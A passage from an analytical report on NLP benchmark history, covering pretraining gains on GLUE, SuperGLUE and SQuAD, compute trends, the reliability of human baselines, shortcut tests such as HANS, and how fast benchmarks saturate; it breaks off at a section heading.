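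Lukas Finnveden had looked at the question in 2020 using the scores from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained models of several sizes in the same way and tested them on the same tasks, so one could draw a curve for each task and extend it to models that did not exist yet. A comment in the debate says that scores rose with size without any real acceleration, except in arithmetic. On most tasks GPT-3 followed the trend of the smaller models, which supports the gradual view. But arithmetic is the kind of case Gwern had in mind, since a forecaster with only the smaller models' scores would have underestimated GPT-3's score there.

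Edouard Harris suggested how both sides could be right about arithmetic. Performance plotted against model size in enough detail may follow a continuous S-curve, but developers increase size in large steps. GPT-3, for example, had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. One such step can move a model from the flat bottom of the curve to halfway up. The ability then improves gradually with size but abruptly over time, and forecasters care about how it changes over time.

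Early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 varied tasks submitted by many researchers, seemed to show abilities appearing abruptly as models grew. RomanS, another commenter, reported that average scores rose slowly up to about ten billion parameters and much faster after that, with some tasks going from nearly zero to almost human. According to a reply, scores between 0 and 1 often trace an S-curve, which is steepest near the middle, and contributors may have preferred tasks that small models could not do at all. The average over such tasks would rise faster at large sizes even if nothing unusual happened to the models. The early results also covered only about 90 of the tasks.

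The Winograd puzzles offer a partial check. GPT-2 scored 70.7% and GPT-3 88.3% on the standard set, while their loss on the Penn Treebank fell from 3.58 to 3.02. That is a gain of about three points for every 0.1 drop in loss, though two models can't show whether the relationship is linear. The earlier scores are more informative. They stayed near 50% for years while perplexity was already falling, and began to climb when Trinh and Le used language models on the puzzles in 2018. Before then, better next-word prediction could not raise Winograd scores, because the systems people entered did not work by predicting text. Both the flat stretch and the later jump are therefore consistent with a smooth fall in perplexity. A forecaster following perplexity would also have had to guess when someone would try a language model on the task.

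## How much of the gain came from pretraining, and how much from size, data and labels?

Pretraining added 15 to 17 points to a transformer's GLUE average in controlled tests, more than any other single change researchers tried. Bigger models and longer training added several more points, mostly in 2019. Labels mattered almost as much as pretraining, since BERT lost 12 points when it had only 500 labelled examples per task. Some of the rise in scores also came from greater compute, which grew about a hundredfold for the leading pretrained models in the thirteen months after GPT.

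### The same network with and without pretraining

The cleanest way to measure the effect of pretraining is to train the same network twice on the same labelled examples, once from pretrained parameters and once from random ones. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) reports this comparison for GPT on eight GLUE tasks, all except WNLI. It also reports results for a pretrained LSTM in place of the transformer.

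| Task | Transformer, no pretraining | Transformer, pretrained (GPT) | Gain | LSTM, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 30.9 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 71.8 |
| CoLA | 18.9 | 45.4 | 26.5 | 30.3 |
| QNLI | 71.2 | 88.1 | 16.9 | 81.1 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 7.3 | 90.5 |
| MNLI | 75.7 | 81.8 | 6.1 | 73.7 |
| QQP | 65.5 | 70.3 | 4.8 | 68.1 |
| MRPC | 79.4 | 82.3 | 2.9 | 83.2 |
| RTE | 53.8 | 56.0 | 2.2 | 54.6 |
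| Average | 59.9 | 74.7 | 14.8 | 69.1 |

Two-thirds of the gain came from STS-B and CoLA, the two tasks scored by correlation. On the other six, pretraining added 6.7 points on average. It did little for RTE, where GPT was only slightly better than guessing and scored below the 61.7 of an older LSTM trained on several tasks at once.

The pretrained LSTM scored 5.6 points below GPT but 9.2 points above the transformer without pretraining, so pretraining mattered more here than architecture. Radford's team did not test an LSTM without pretraining, so how much pretraining helped the LSTM is unknown. They did vary how many of GPT's layers they copied into the new model. Copying only the word embeddings helped, and each additional layer increased the gain, which reached 9% on MNLI when they copied the full network.

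In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Google's T5 team ran the same comparison on more tests. They pretrained a model with about 220 million parameters on 34 billion word pieces of web text. They trained it ten times from scratch to see how much scores varied by chance.

| Test (development set) | No pretraining | Pretrained | Gain | Standard deviation between runs |
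|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, without WNLI | 66.2 | 83.3 | 17.1 | 0.2 |
| SuperGLUE | 53.0 | 71.4 | 18.3 | 0.4 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 50.3 | 80.9 | 30.6 | 0.3 |
| English to Romanian | 24.0 | 27.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| English to German | 25.9 | 27.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| English to French | 39.8 | 39.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gains on the first three tests are dozens of times larger than the chance variation. The translation rows use a different scale. Pretraining stopped helping on French, where the dataset is so large that the model could learn the task from human translations alone. Romanian, which has far fewer translations, gained the most of the three languages.

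These experiments measure how much pretraining adds to a plain transformer, which is more than it added to the record score. Nobody in 2017 would have entered a transformer with random starting weights on SQuAD. By early 2018 the best single system without ELMo had an F1 of 84.4. Exact match ran six to nine points below F1 for the leading systems, so that corresponds to an exact match score of roughly 75 to 79. The pretrained T5 model beat this by two to six points, but it beat the version without pretraining by 31. The older systems made up much of the difference with hand-designed architectures and word embeddings.

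### Size and the choice of prediction task

Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, the same size as GPT. On the eight tasks other than WNLI, GPT averaged 75.1 and BERT-base 79.6. BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters, averaged 82.1. So 4.5 of the seven points between GPT and BERT-large came without any increase in size.

Those 4.5 points still mix several changes, because BERT also had four times as many words to train on. To separate them, the team retrained BERT-base with parts of its pretraining removed:

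| Version of BERT-base | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full pretraining | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| no next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| left to right only, like GPT | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

Predicting hidden words instead of the next word raised the score by ten points on SQuAD but by half a point on film reviews. The SQuAD gap makes sense because a left-to-right model has to mark the answer without using any of the words after it. Adding a bidirectional LSTM on top of the left-to-right model raised its SQuAD score to 84.9. On MNLI, the left-to-right model scored 82.1 on the development set, the same as GPT on the test set, although it was trained on more text. The comparison is loose because the sets differ, but it suggests that the extra text did little for MNLI without the new prediction task.

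Larger models scored higher at every size tested. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9 with three layers to 81.9 with six, 84.4 with twelve and 86.6 with twenty-four wider layers. On MRPC, which has only about 3,600 training examples, it rose from 79.8 to 87.8 over the same range. Even the pretrained three-layer model did better on MNLI than Radford's twelve-layer transformer without pretraining (75.7).

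Fine-tuning mattered much less on name recognition where, as described earlier, freezing BERT's weights cost only 0.3 points.

### RoBERTa: the same architecture, trained for longer

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT-large's architecture and hidden-word prediction, and changed the rest in stages. The table adds an estimate of how much text each version processed, counting repeats, based on the batch sizes and numbers of steps.

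| Stage | Word pieces processed | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | up to 137 billion | 86.6 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
| new training recipe, same books and Wikipedia | 420 billion | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| ten times as much text | 420 billion | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| three times as many steps | 1.3 trillion | 90.0 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| five times as many steps | 2.1 trillion | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

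The first change produced two-thirds of the gain on MNLI and nearly three-quarters of the gain on SQuAD 2.0. Liu's team credit it to their design choices, because the text was the same as BERT's, but RoBERTa went through that text at least three times as often. (The ratio may be closer to ten, because Devlin's team used short passages for 90% of BERT's training steps. That would cut BERT's total to about 43 billion word pieces, unless they enlarged the batches to compensate.) In Liu's tests on the smaller BERT, recipe changes that kept the number of passes the same moved the MNLI score by less than a point, so much of the 2.4-point gain on MNLI probably came from extra training. On SQuAD 2.0, recipe changes alone added two to three points to the smaller model's score.

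Ten times as much text added only 0.3 points on MNLI when the amount of training stayed fixed. More text probably matters more in longer runs, where the model would see a small collection many times, but the team did not test this.

RTE shows most clearly how much room BERT had left for improvement. After more pretraining, a single model with the same architecture and the same 2,500 labelled examples scored 86.6 on the development set, up from 70.4. Microsoft's MT-DNN had reached 85.1 on the test set by May 2019 with the help of labels from MNLI. More pretraining could apparently substitute for those extra labels.

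RoBERTa also weakens the case for some of the newer ideas of 2019. XLNet, which predicts words in shuffled order, had beaten BERT on MNLI by 1.8 points using the same text. Trained on that text, RoBERTa beat XLNet by 0.6 points while keeping BERT's prediction task. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", and added that rival methods might also improve with more tuning.

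### What "pretrained" leaves out

A pretrained model's GLUE score also depends on the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. To measure this effect, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT-large on smaller samples of each task's training set.

| Labelled examples per task | GLUE average | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (634 to 393,000) | 80.5 | 86.3 | 92.7 | 60.5 | 70.1 |
| at most 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 89.2 | 57.6 | 69.2 |
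| at most 1,000 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 49.0 | 65.6 |
| at most 500 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 85.7 | 37.2 | 61.5 |

(RTE has only 2,500 examples, so its first two rows repeat the same experiment, and the 0.9-point difference between them is chance.)

The MNLI score fell by 24 points and the QNLI score by only 7, although both full datasets have over 100,000 examples. Nangia and Bowman suggest that QNLI fell less partly because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data.

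With 500 examples per task, BERT scored 66.5, about the same as the 70.0 that the best systems at GLUE's launch reached with the full training sets. The full sets contain about 950,000 examples and BERT's reduced ones at most 4,500, so pretraining BERT had about the same effect as a two-hundredfold increase in labels. The remaining labels then added 12 points, slightly more than BERT's 10.5-point lead over the best launch system, so BERT would not have set a GLUE record in 2018 without large labelled datasets.

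Pretraining gave GPT some ability to classify film reviews without labelled examples. OpenAI added the word "very" after each review and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more likely next word. This method got about 80% right, compared with 91.3% after fine-tuning on 67,000 labelled examples.

BERT's 80.5 on a trend line therefore reflects both pretraining and labels. A trend line from 2017 onward for new tasks with a few hundred examples would have been lower and, at least until RoBERTa, would have had more room for improvement.

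### Did spending on language models jump?

Only some of these models have published figures for training compute. For the others, the table uses the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × word pieces processed. *mT5* (2020), a paper on a multilingual version of T5, gives the amount of text processed in training T5.

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
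| ELMo | February 2018 | about 5 × 10¹⁸ | – | formula, assuming ten passes through 800 million words |
| GPT | June 2018 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 graphics processors for a month | OpenAI |
| BERT-large | October 2018 | up to 3 × 10²⁰ | 64 Google chips for four days | formula, 137 billion word pieces |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1,024 graphics processors for about a day | Epoch AI |
| T5, largest | October 2019 | 3 to 7 × 10²² | – | formula, 1 trillion word pieces |
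| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10,000 processors | Epoch AI |

The formula is rough. For RoBERTa it gives about half the figure in Epoch AI's data. For T5 it gives 7 × 10²², which is probably too high because each word piece passes through only one of the model's two halves.

Training compute rose about a hundredfold in the thirteen months from GPT to RoBERTa. According to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, compute across the whole field had been doubling every five to six months, a rate that would have produced a four- to sixfold rise over the same period. If the trend is extended from GPT with a six-month doubling time, RoBERTa was a little over two years ahead of it and T5 was three to three and a half years ahead. Training compute for this kind of model therefore jumped in 2019.

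GPT was a low starting point, though. A translation system from September 2014 used 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a language model called SNM-skip used 3 × 10²⁰ that December, as much as BERT did four years later. By the time of BERT, other parts of AI were using far more. The version of DeepMind's Go program that Epoch AI dates to January 2016 used 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, and two of its successors passed 10²³ in 2017. Epoch AI finds that language models took about two years to catch up. BERT used less than a three-hundredth of the operations that DeepMind, which had the same parent company as BERT's developer, had used on Go a year earlier.

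Measured from 2014, the 2019 burst in training compute looks more like language models catching up with the rest of the field. If compute had doubled every six months from the levels of the two 2014 systems, it would have reached between 1.4 and 5.6 × 10²³ operations by May 2020, and GPT-3 falls inside that range. This is suggestive at best, because it uses two starting points and a growth rate borrowed from other kinds of AI.

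### Does it matter whether money or an idea caused the jump?

Many people who expect AI to progress smoothly treat a jump in spending as a different kind of event from a jump in technology. Spending depends on budgets, chip purchases and a few companies' willingness to pay, all of which outsiders can follow to some degree. If the relation between compute and performance is regular, forecasters can predict scores from expected budgets. Even a large jump in spending also puts compute only a limited number of years ahead of its trend. If compute doubles every six months, a sudden 10,000-fold increase would be less than seven years ahead, and a ten-year lead would require twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase.

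The record of 2018 and 2019 gives this argument some support. In June 2018 OpenAI noted that it had trained GPT on a single eight-processor machine with about 5 gigabytes of text, which left significant room for improvement with more hardware and text. In October, Devlin and colleagues reported that doubling the smaller BERT's training from 500,000 to a million steps added almost a point on MNLI. RoBERTa processed about fifteen times as much text as BERT, or nearly four doublings. At almost a point per doubling, a reader of the BERT paper could have predicted a gain of nearly four points, and the actual gain was 3.6. The agreement is partly luck, since the two models differed in size and recipe, but the forecast required only a published result and a guess about budgets.

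Increases in model size can also surprise people. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced three months before.

The main objection is that compute was available before 2018, but nobody had a good reason to use it on language. A transformer without pretraining learns only from the labelled examples, and RTE has 2,500 of them. Training on them for a hundred times as long would mostly make the network memorise them. Pretraining gave researchers a nearly unlimited supply of text, on which more compute kept improving results.

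The way a pretrained model was used on a new task also mattered. Devlin's team note that researchers who had used pretrained models as frozen sources of embeddings got mixed results from doubling the number of layers. One group found that widening the network from 200 to 600 units helped, but widening it further to 1,000 did not. Devlin's team suspected that small tasks could benefit from a large model when the whole network was fine-tuned. If they were right, spending BERT's budget on frozen embeddings in 2016 would have produced much smaller gains.

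The timing suggests that the gains of 2018 came more from new methods than from extra compute, and that the reverse was true in 2019. GPT and BERT raised the best GLUE score from 70.0 to 80.5 with no more compute than researchers had used on language in 2014. In 2019, RoBERTa used about thirty times as much compute as BERT, and T5 at least a hundred times as much, with few new ideas. Even the 2018 method wasn't entirely new, since Dai and Le had fine-tuned a whole pretrained network in 2015, but they lacked the transformer and a much larger and more general collection of text.

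By the spending argument, someone extrapolating scores in 2017 should have plotted compute as well. They would have noticed that Go programs were using hundreds of times more compute than language models, and could have guessed that the gap would close. But they could not have used that guess to predict a GLUE score, because nobody had yet measured how much extra compute improved a pretrained transformer. GPT and BERT provided those measurements, and from October 2018 it was possible to forecast the following year's scores.

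If the idea of pretraining caused the gain, better data on budgets would not have helped a forecaster in 2017. The forecaster could only have widened the range of predicted outcomes, perhaps by looking for methods that had worked on a small scale and asking what would happen with a hundred times more compute. Dai and Le's method, then two years old, would have been a candidate.

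## Did passing the human baseline mean human-level understanding?

Passing the human baseline did not mean human-level understanding. The baselines for GLUE and SuperGLUE came mostly from crowdworkers who had practised each task on 20 or 30 examples, and researchers found that models could earn part of their score from cues that have little to do with understanding. Later models did far better on the tests that exposed those cues, though some weaknesses remained. When the benchmarks are used to measure progress, these faults mostly affect the level of the human baseline and the point at which scores reach their ceiling.

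### How researchers measured human performance

For GLUE's human baseline, Nangia and Bowman hired workers on an online labelling platform. Each worker read short instructions for a task and practised on 20 examples. Anyone who got fewer than 65% right could not continue, but this was a weak filter because workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. They then drew 500 random test items per task (145 for the tiny WNLI), collected five answers to each and took the majority answer, or the average rating for the similarity task.

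Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure for four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to label test items. Five of them labelled each of 100 test items per task, or the full test set for the pronoun task. For the other four tasks, the team took human scores from earlier papers, whose methods differed.

A majority of five usually beats a single person. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time:

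10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

Annotators tend to get the same items wrong, so voting helps less in practice. The human score of 80.0 on WiC, SuperGLUE's word-sense task, is an average over individuals and involved no vote.

Small samples make the human baselines less precise. On a task where people score about 90, a baseline measured on 500 items is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, and one measured on 100 items by about six. Across a whole suite, these errors partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about one point. That is more than the margins by which MT-DNN (0.5) and a single DeBERTa model (0.1) passed the baselines.

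Dropping tasks that were too easy for BERT also raised SuperGLUE's human baseline, because the remaining tasks were ones on which briefly trained workers did well. On PAWS-Wiki, a rejected paraphrase test, BERT scored 91.9% and such workers scored 84%.

### How far the figure depends on the method

Nangia and Bowman also scored people and BERT on only the items where all five annotators agreed. The table shows the average score and the scores on four of the nine tasks. Where a task has two metrics, it gives their mean.

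| | Humans, all items | Humans, unanimous items | BERT, all items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 93.7 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| CoLA (acceptability) | 66.4 | 83.6 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| MRPC (news paraphrase) | 83.6 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 90.8 |
| QQP (Quora paraphrase) | 70.0 | 81.8 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 95.9 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 59.3 |

On examples where all five annotators agreed, the human lead over BERT grows from 6.6 points to 10.2. On MRPC, people go from trailing BERT to slightly leading it. Nangia and Bowman take this as a sign that vague instructions had held the annotators back, while BERT could learn the labelling conventions from thousands of examples. BERT still leads on the Quora pairs, where the official label contradicted the annotators' unanimous answer about one time in ten.

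However, 93.7 isn't a better baseline than 87.1, because keeping only items on which people agree removes many of the items they get wrong, which necessarily favours them. The difference between the two scores shows that a change of method can move the human score by more than the gap between BERT and the annotators.

The human baseline also depends on the annotators' expertise. In the CoLA study, five linguistics PhD students labeled 200 sentences, and their majority answers scored 71.3, against 66.4 for Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman called their figure a conservative estimate for this reason.

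### An audit of "superhuman" scores

By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) compared SuperGLUE's five best systems with the human baseline. At least one system beat the baseline on six of the ten tests, which include two diagnostic sets. The widest lead was 7.8 points, on MultiRC, which tests reading comprehension of paragraphs.

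The comparison between people and models was uneven. Models answered all 3,245 test questions in BoolQ, the yes-or-no task, but people answered only 100. Workers on the news task ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported the pay for MultiRC. Models had two of their largest leads on ReCoRD and MultiRC, so poorly motivated workers may explain part of those leads.

Some official answers are also wrong. The official answer to one BoolQ question, whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, is yes, although the passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a fine-tuned model may not if its training set contains the same labelling habits.

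Other items have no clear answer. Twenty-five people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen labelled six WiC items. In one, they had to decide whether "line" has the same sense in a sentence about a dead phone line and in the phrase "A dedicated line". Fourteen said no and eleven said yes, which is the official answer.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the models were superhuman or that people were still better. That is a fair reading of the baselines, but tests built to expose shortcuts give more direct evidence of what the models had learned.

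### Guessing the label from one sentence

Crowdworkers built SNLI, a large inference dataset from 2015, by writing three sentences for each photo caption: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" as the true sentence. The possible one adds that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one says she is not taking money for them.

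In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the three kinds of sentence differ in style. True ones tend to be short and vague ("at least", "outdoors", "animal"). Possible ones add a purpose or cause, and false ones often contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping". The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors.

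A simple word-counting classifier that never saw the captions got 67.0% of SNLI's labels right, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, the inference dataset in GLUE, it got about 53% right, against 35%.

They then divided each test set into an easy part that this classifier got right and a hard part that it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three systems they tested, scored 86.5 on all of SNLI but only 72.7 on the hard part. The split slightly exaggerates the fault, since the easy part also contains genuine inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

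Later models closed much of the gap. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters and ran them on dozens of such tests. The best score on SNLI's hard part was 85.5, 6.6 points below the same model's score on the ordinary test. The difference for DIIN had been 13.8 points.

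### Counting shared words

A model can also do well on inference by assuming that a text entails any claim made from its own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS on which this assumption fails. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge," but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words.

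HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and in half of them the first sentence entails the second. The pairs test whether a model assumes that a sentence entails any claim built from its words, any unbroken run of its words ("The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced), or any complete clause in it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept).

The smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the true entailments right. When the claim did not follow from the premise, it was right 16% of the time if the claim rearranged the premise's words, 4% if it copied an unbroken run of them, and 16% if it copied a whole clause. Guessing would score 50%. Older networks mostly scored between 1% and 3% on these pairs.

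People did not share this weakness. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair. Three linguists averaged 97%.

MNLI's training set does little to discourage a model from relying on shared words. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in which the shared-word rule works and 261 in which it fails. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT solved nearly all of HANS. But when they left some templates out of the added pairs, BERT failed on several of those templates, so part of the improvement came from learning the templates.

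Several later results bear on how serious the fault was:

- The larger version of RoBERTa scored 77.1% on HANS as a whole in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). BERT's figures above average to about 55%.
- Gupta and colleagues report best scores of 98.9 for shared words, 71.2 for clauses and 70.3 for unbroken runs.
- In *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022), BERT got only 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs right when every word of the claim appeared in the text, but 83.0% when between 80% and 100% did.
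- *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that models scored 56.2% on HANS pairs with high overlap and no entailment, but 93.6% on pairs of that type from MNLI itself. HANS also depends on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and "probably".

Models did use the shortcut, but less broadly than HANS results suggest. Newer models largely overcame the simplest form of the shortcut.

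### Misleading sentences in SQuAD

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ended each SQuAD paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system answered Jeff Dean.

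To write the sentences, a program changed key words in the question (so "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign"), made up an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. In AddSent, the harsher version of the test, the program tried up to five such sentences and kept whichever lowered the system's score most. In AddOneSent, it picked one at random.

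Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent. The table follows the scores through later models.

| System | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, 2016 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| best 2017 score in each column | 81.1 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BERT, smaller version, 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, smaller version, 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
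| best of Gupta's 19 models, 2023 | 93.8 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| crowdworkers | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Much of the drop in human scores on AddSent comes from the test's design, which gives every test-taker up to five chances to make a mistake. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison. The best models scored 33 points below people on it in 2017 and about four points below in 2023.

### GLUE's own warning

GLUE's diagnostic set consists of expert-written sentence pairs, each testing a particular feature of language. When the leading system passed GLUE's human baseline in 2019, Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 0.42 on this set, against 0.80 for people. These scores use a version of the Matthews correlation extended to three labels.

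Models had improved on double negation but remained at chance or below on other features, including inference under words like "no". For example, "Nobody owns a dog" entails "Nobody owns a poodle", although in most sentences a claim about dogs doesn't carry over to poodles.

SuperGLUE kept the set with two labels instead of three. On a 100-point scale, BERT scored 23, BERT with extra training data 38, and people 77. Among the five leading SuperGLUE systems that Declerck and colleagues list, four scored between 67.8 and 72.9. The fifth, Vega v2, scored −0.4, so close to chance that its developers probably didn't submit serious predictions for this part. The top score of 72.9 closed about nine-tenths of the gap between BERT and people, but it was still below the human score two years after a system's average SuperGLUE score first passed the human baseline.

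### Bowman's reply

Samuel Bowman, who helped build SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, also co-wrote the Gururangan paper. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he accepts that the negative results are valid and that hype is a problem, but he objects to how other researchers use those results. Many papers cite Jia and Liang as evidence about current systems, but the systems in that study predate pretrained language models, and by 2019 newer ones had halved the error rate.

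Research on models' failures generally lags behind the newest models. Bowman took ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, all on pretrained models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Readers of this literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. The difference can be large, as on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, where BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa reached 96%.

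Bowman is particularly critical of scores on tests that people write by trying examples on a model and keeping only those it gets wrong. Any model that ever makes a mistake would score zero on a test made entirely of its mistakes. Annotators disagree often enough that one could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) is the best-known test of this kind. RoBERTa, trained on its examples, scored about 43% on each of the two later rounds, barely better than a version that saw only the claims without the texts. In *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), the largest models tested scored at most 70% on the third round when given a few solved examples in the prompt. By Bowman's argument, the rise is informative, but neither score measures how much of inference a model has mastered.

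Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Bowman also argues that researchers' credibility is at stake, because an operator who can see that a system works will not trust researchers who claim it understands nothing, even when they are right that the system does harm.

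The later scores support Bowman's claims about SQuAD and the shared-word habit more than those about basic competence. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the Quora pairs, the GLUE task on which models beat people by the widest margin. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test. On seven of 53 sets of simple checks, on topics such as negation and synonyms, no model scored above 60%. The best score on a test of pairs with scrambled words was 50.9%. The models were not all from BERT's generation, and the largest had 13 billion parameters.

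### Level, slope or ceiling?

An unreliable human baseline affects the date when models pass it but not their scores. If GLUE's annotators had matched the linguists on CoLA and, with better instructions, had matched MT-DNN on the Quora pairs, the baseline would have been 89.0 instead of 87.1, and models would have passed it in the autumn of 2019 instead of June. The date for SuperGLUE is more sensitive to the baseline because the best score had almost stopped rising. Models would have passed a baseline one point lower in October 2019 instead of January 2021, and a baseline one point higher in 2022.

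Shortcuts raise the level of the scores, and they can also distort the slope. If a share s of the items can be solved by a shortcut that every system knows, and a system gets a fraction a of the rest right, its score is

s + (1 − s) × a.

If the shortcut solves a share s = 0.67 of the test, as in SNLI, a system that improves from 70% to 85% on the rest moves only from 90% to 95% overall. The full test therefore understates progress once systems have learned the shortcut. It overstates progress while they are still learning it, which may partly explain why SNLI scores rose so fast in 2015.

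Scores are much lower on the adversarial version of SQuAD, which removes the shortcut, than on ordinary SQuAD, but there is no jump at BERT on either version. On AddOneSent, the best systems removed 37% of the errors between mid-2016 and mid-2017, and by October 2018 BERT had removed 36% of the rest. On AddSent, the figures are 30% and 33%. The adversarial trend has only three points, and the larger BERT would have scored somewhat higher.

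Scores improved later on HANS than on MNLI. On MNLI, BERT scored seven points higher than ESIM, a strong network from before BERT. On HANS, ESIM averages 50%, BERT 55% and the larger RoBERTa 77%, so most of the improvement came with models from 2019, although comparing a small BERT with a large RoBERTa exaggerates the contrast.

Wrong and ambiguous labels limit how high a system can score. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items where the answer from Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, differed from the official label, and found some ambiguity in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. For another, most people had chosen it over the official label. By then the best models were scoring between 80% and 90% on the easier inference tests. If most of the remaining errors come from such labels, any system's scores will level off near there.

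## Have other benchmarks saturated as fast?

Some benchmarks have saturated as quickly as GLUE and SuperGLUE, but many have not. Systems passed the human score on SQuAD 1.1 seventeen months after its release, on GLUE after fourteen months, and on SuperGLUE after twenty. On MMLU, a broad exam from 2020, this took more than three years. In the largest survey, about a third of the score records long enough to show a trend flattened early. Roughly half of the language tests in current use no longer separate the best models.

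### One chart for many tests

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew a widely copied picture of benchmark saturation. They rescaled popular tests so that each starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches people. Older tests took decades to reach 0, and newer ones took a few years. In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart for the company Contextual AI and gave the formula:

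rescaled score = (score − human baseline) ÷ |starting score − human baseline|.

The rescaled score is a model's score minus the human score, divided by the gap between the human score and the best result in the paper that introduced the test. A rescaled score of −1 matches that first result, and 0 matches the human score. On GLUE, BERT's 80.5 becomes (80.5 − 87.1) ÷ 17.1 = −0.39, and MT-DNN's 87.6 becomes 0.03.

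Kiela et al. say that GLUE saturated within a year of its release and SuperGLUE even faster. Both claims are imprecise, judging by the dates given above.

The rescaling hides how much further systems had to climb on some tests than on others, since the distance from −1 to 0 is 17.1 points on GLUE and 35.8 on SQuAD 1.1. The steepness of each line also depends on which systems the test's makers tried first. SQuAD's starting score came from logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and neural networks raised it from −1 to −0.16 on the chart within five months. That rise was steeper than GLUE's in its first six months, and it came in 2016, before ELMo, GPT or BERT.

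GLUE's line starts from a network that already used ELMo. If Wang and colleagues had tested only averaged GloVe vectors, the line would have started from a score of 58.9, with the ELMo system at −0.61 on the day of release and BERT at −0.23. The chart is good evidence that newer benchmarks saturate faster, but weak evidence about how fast the systems improved.

### Thousands of benchmarks, few long records

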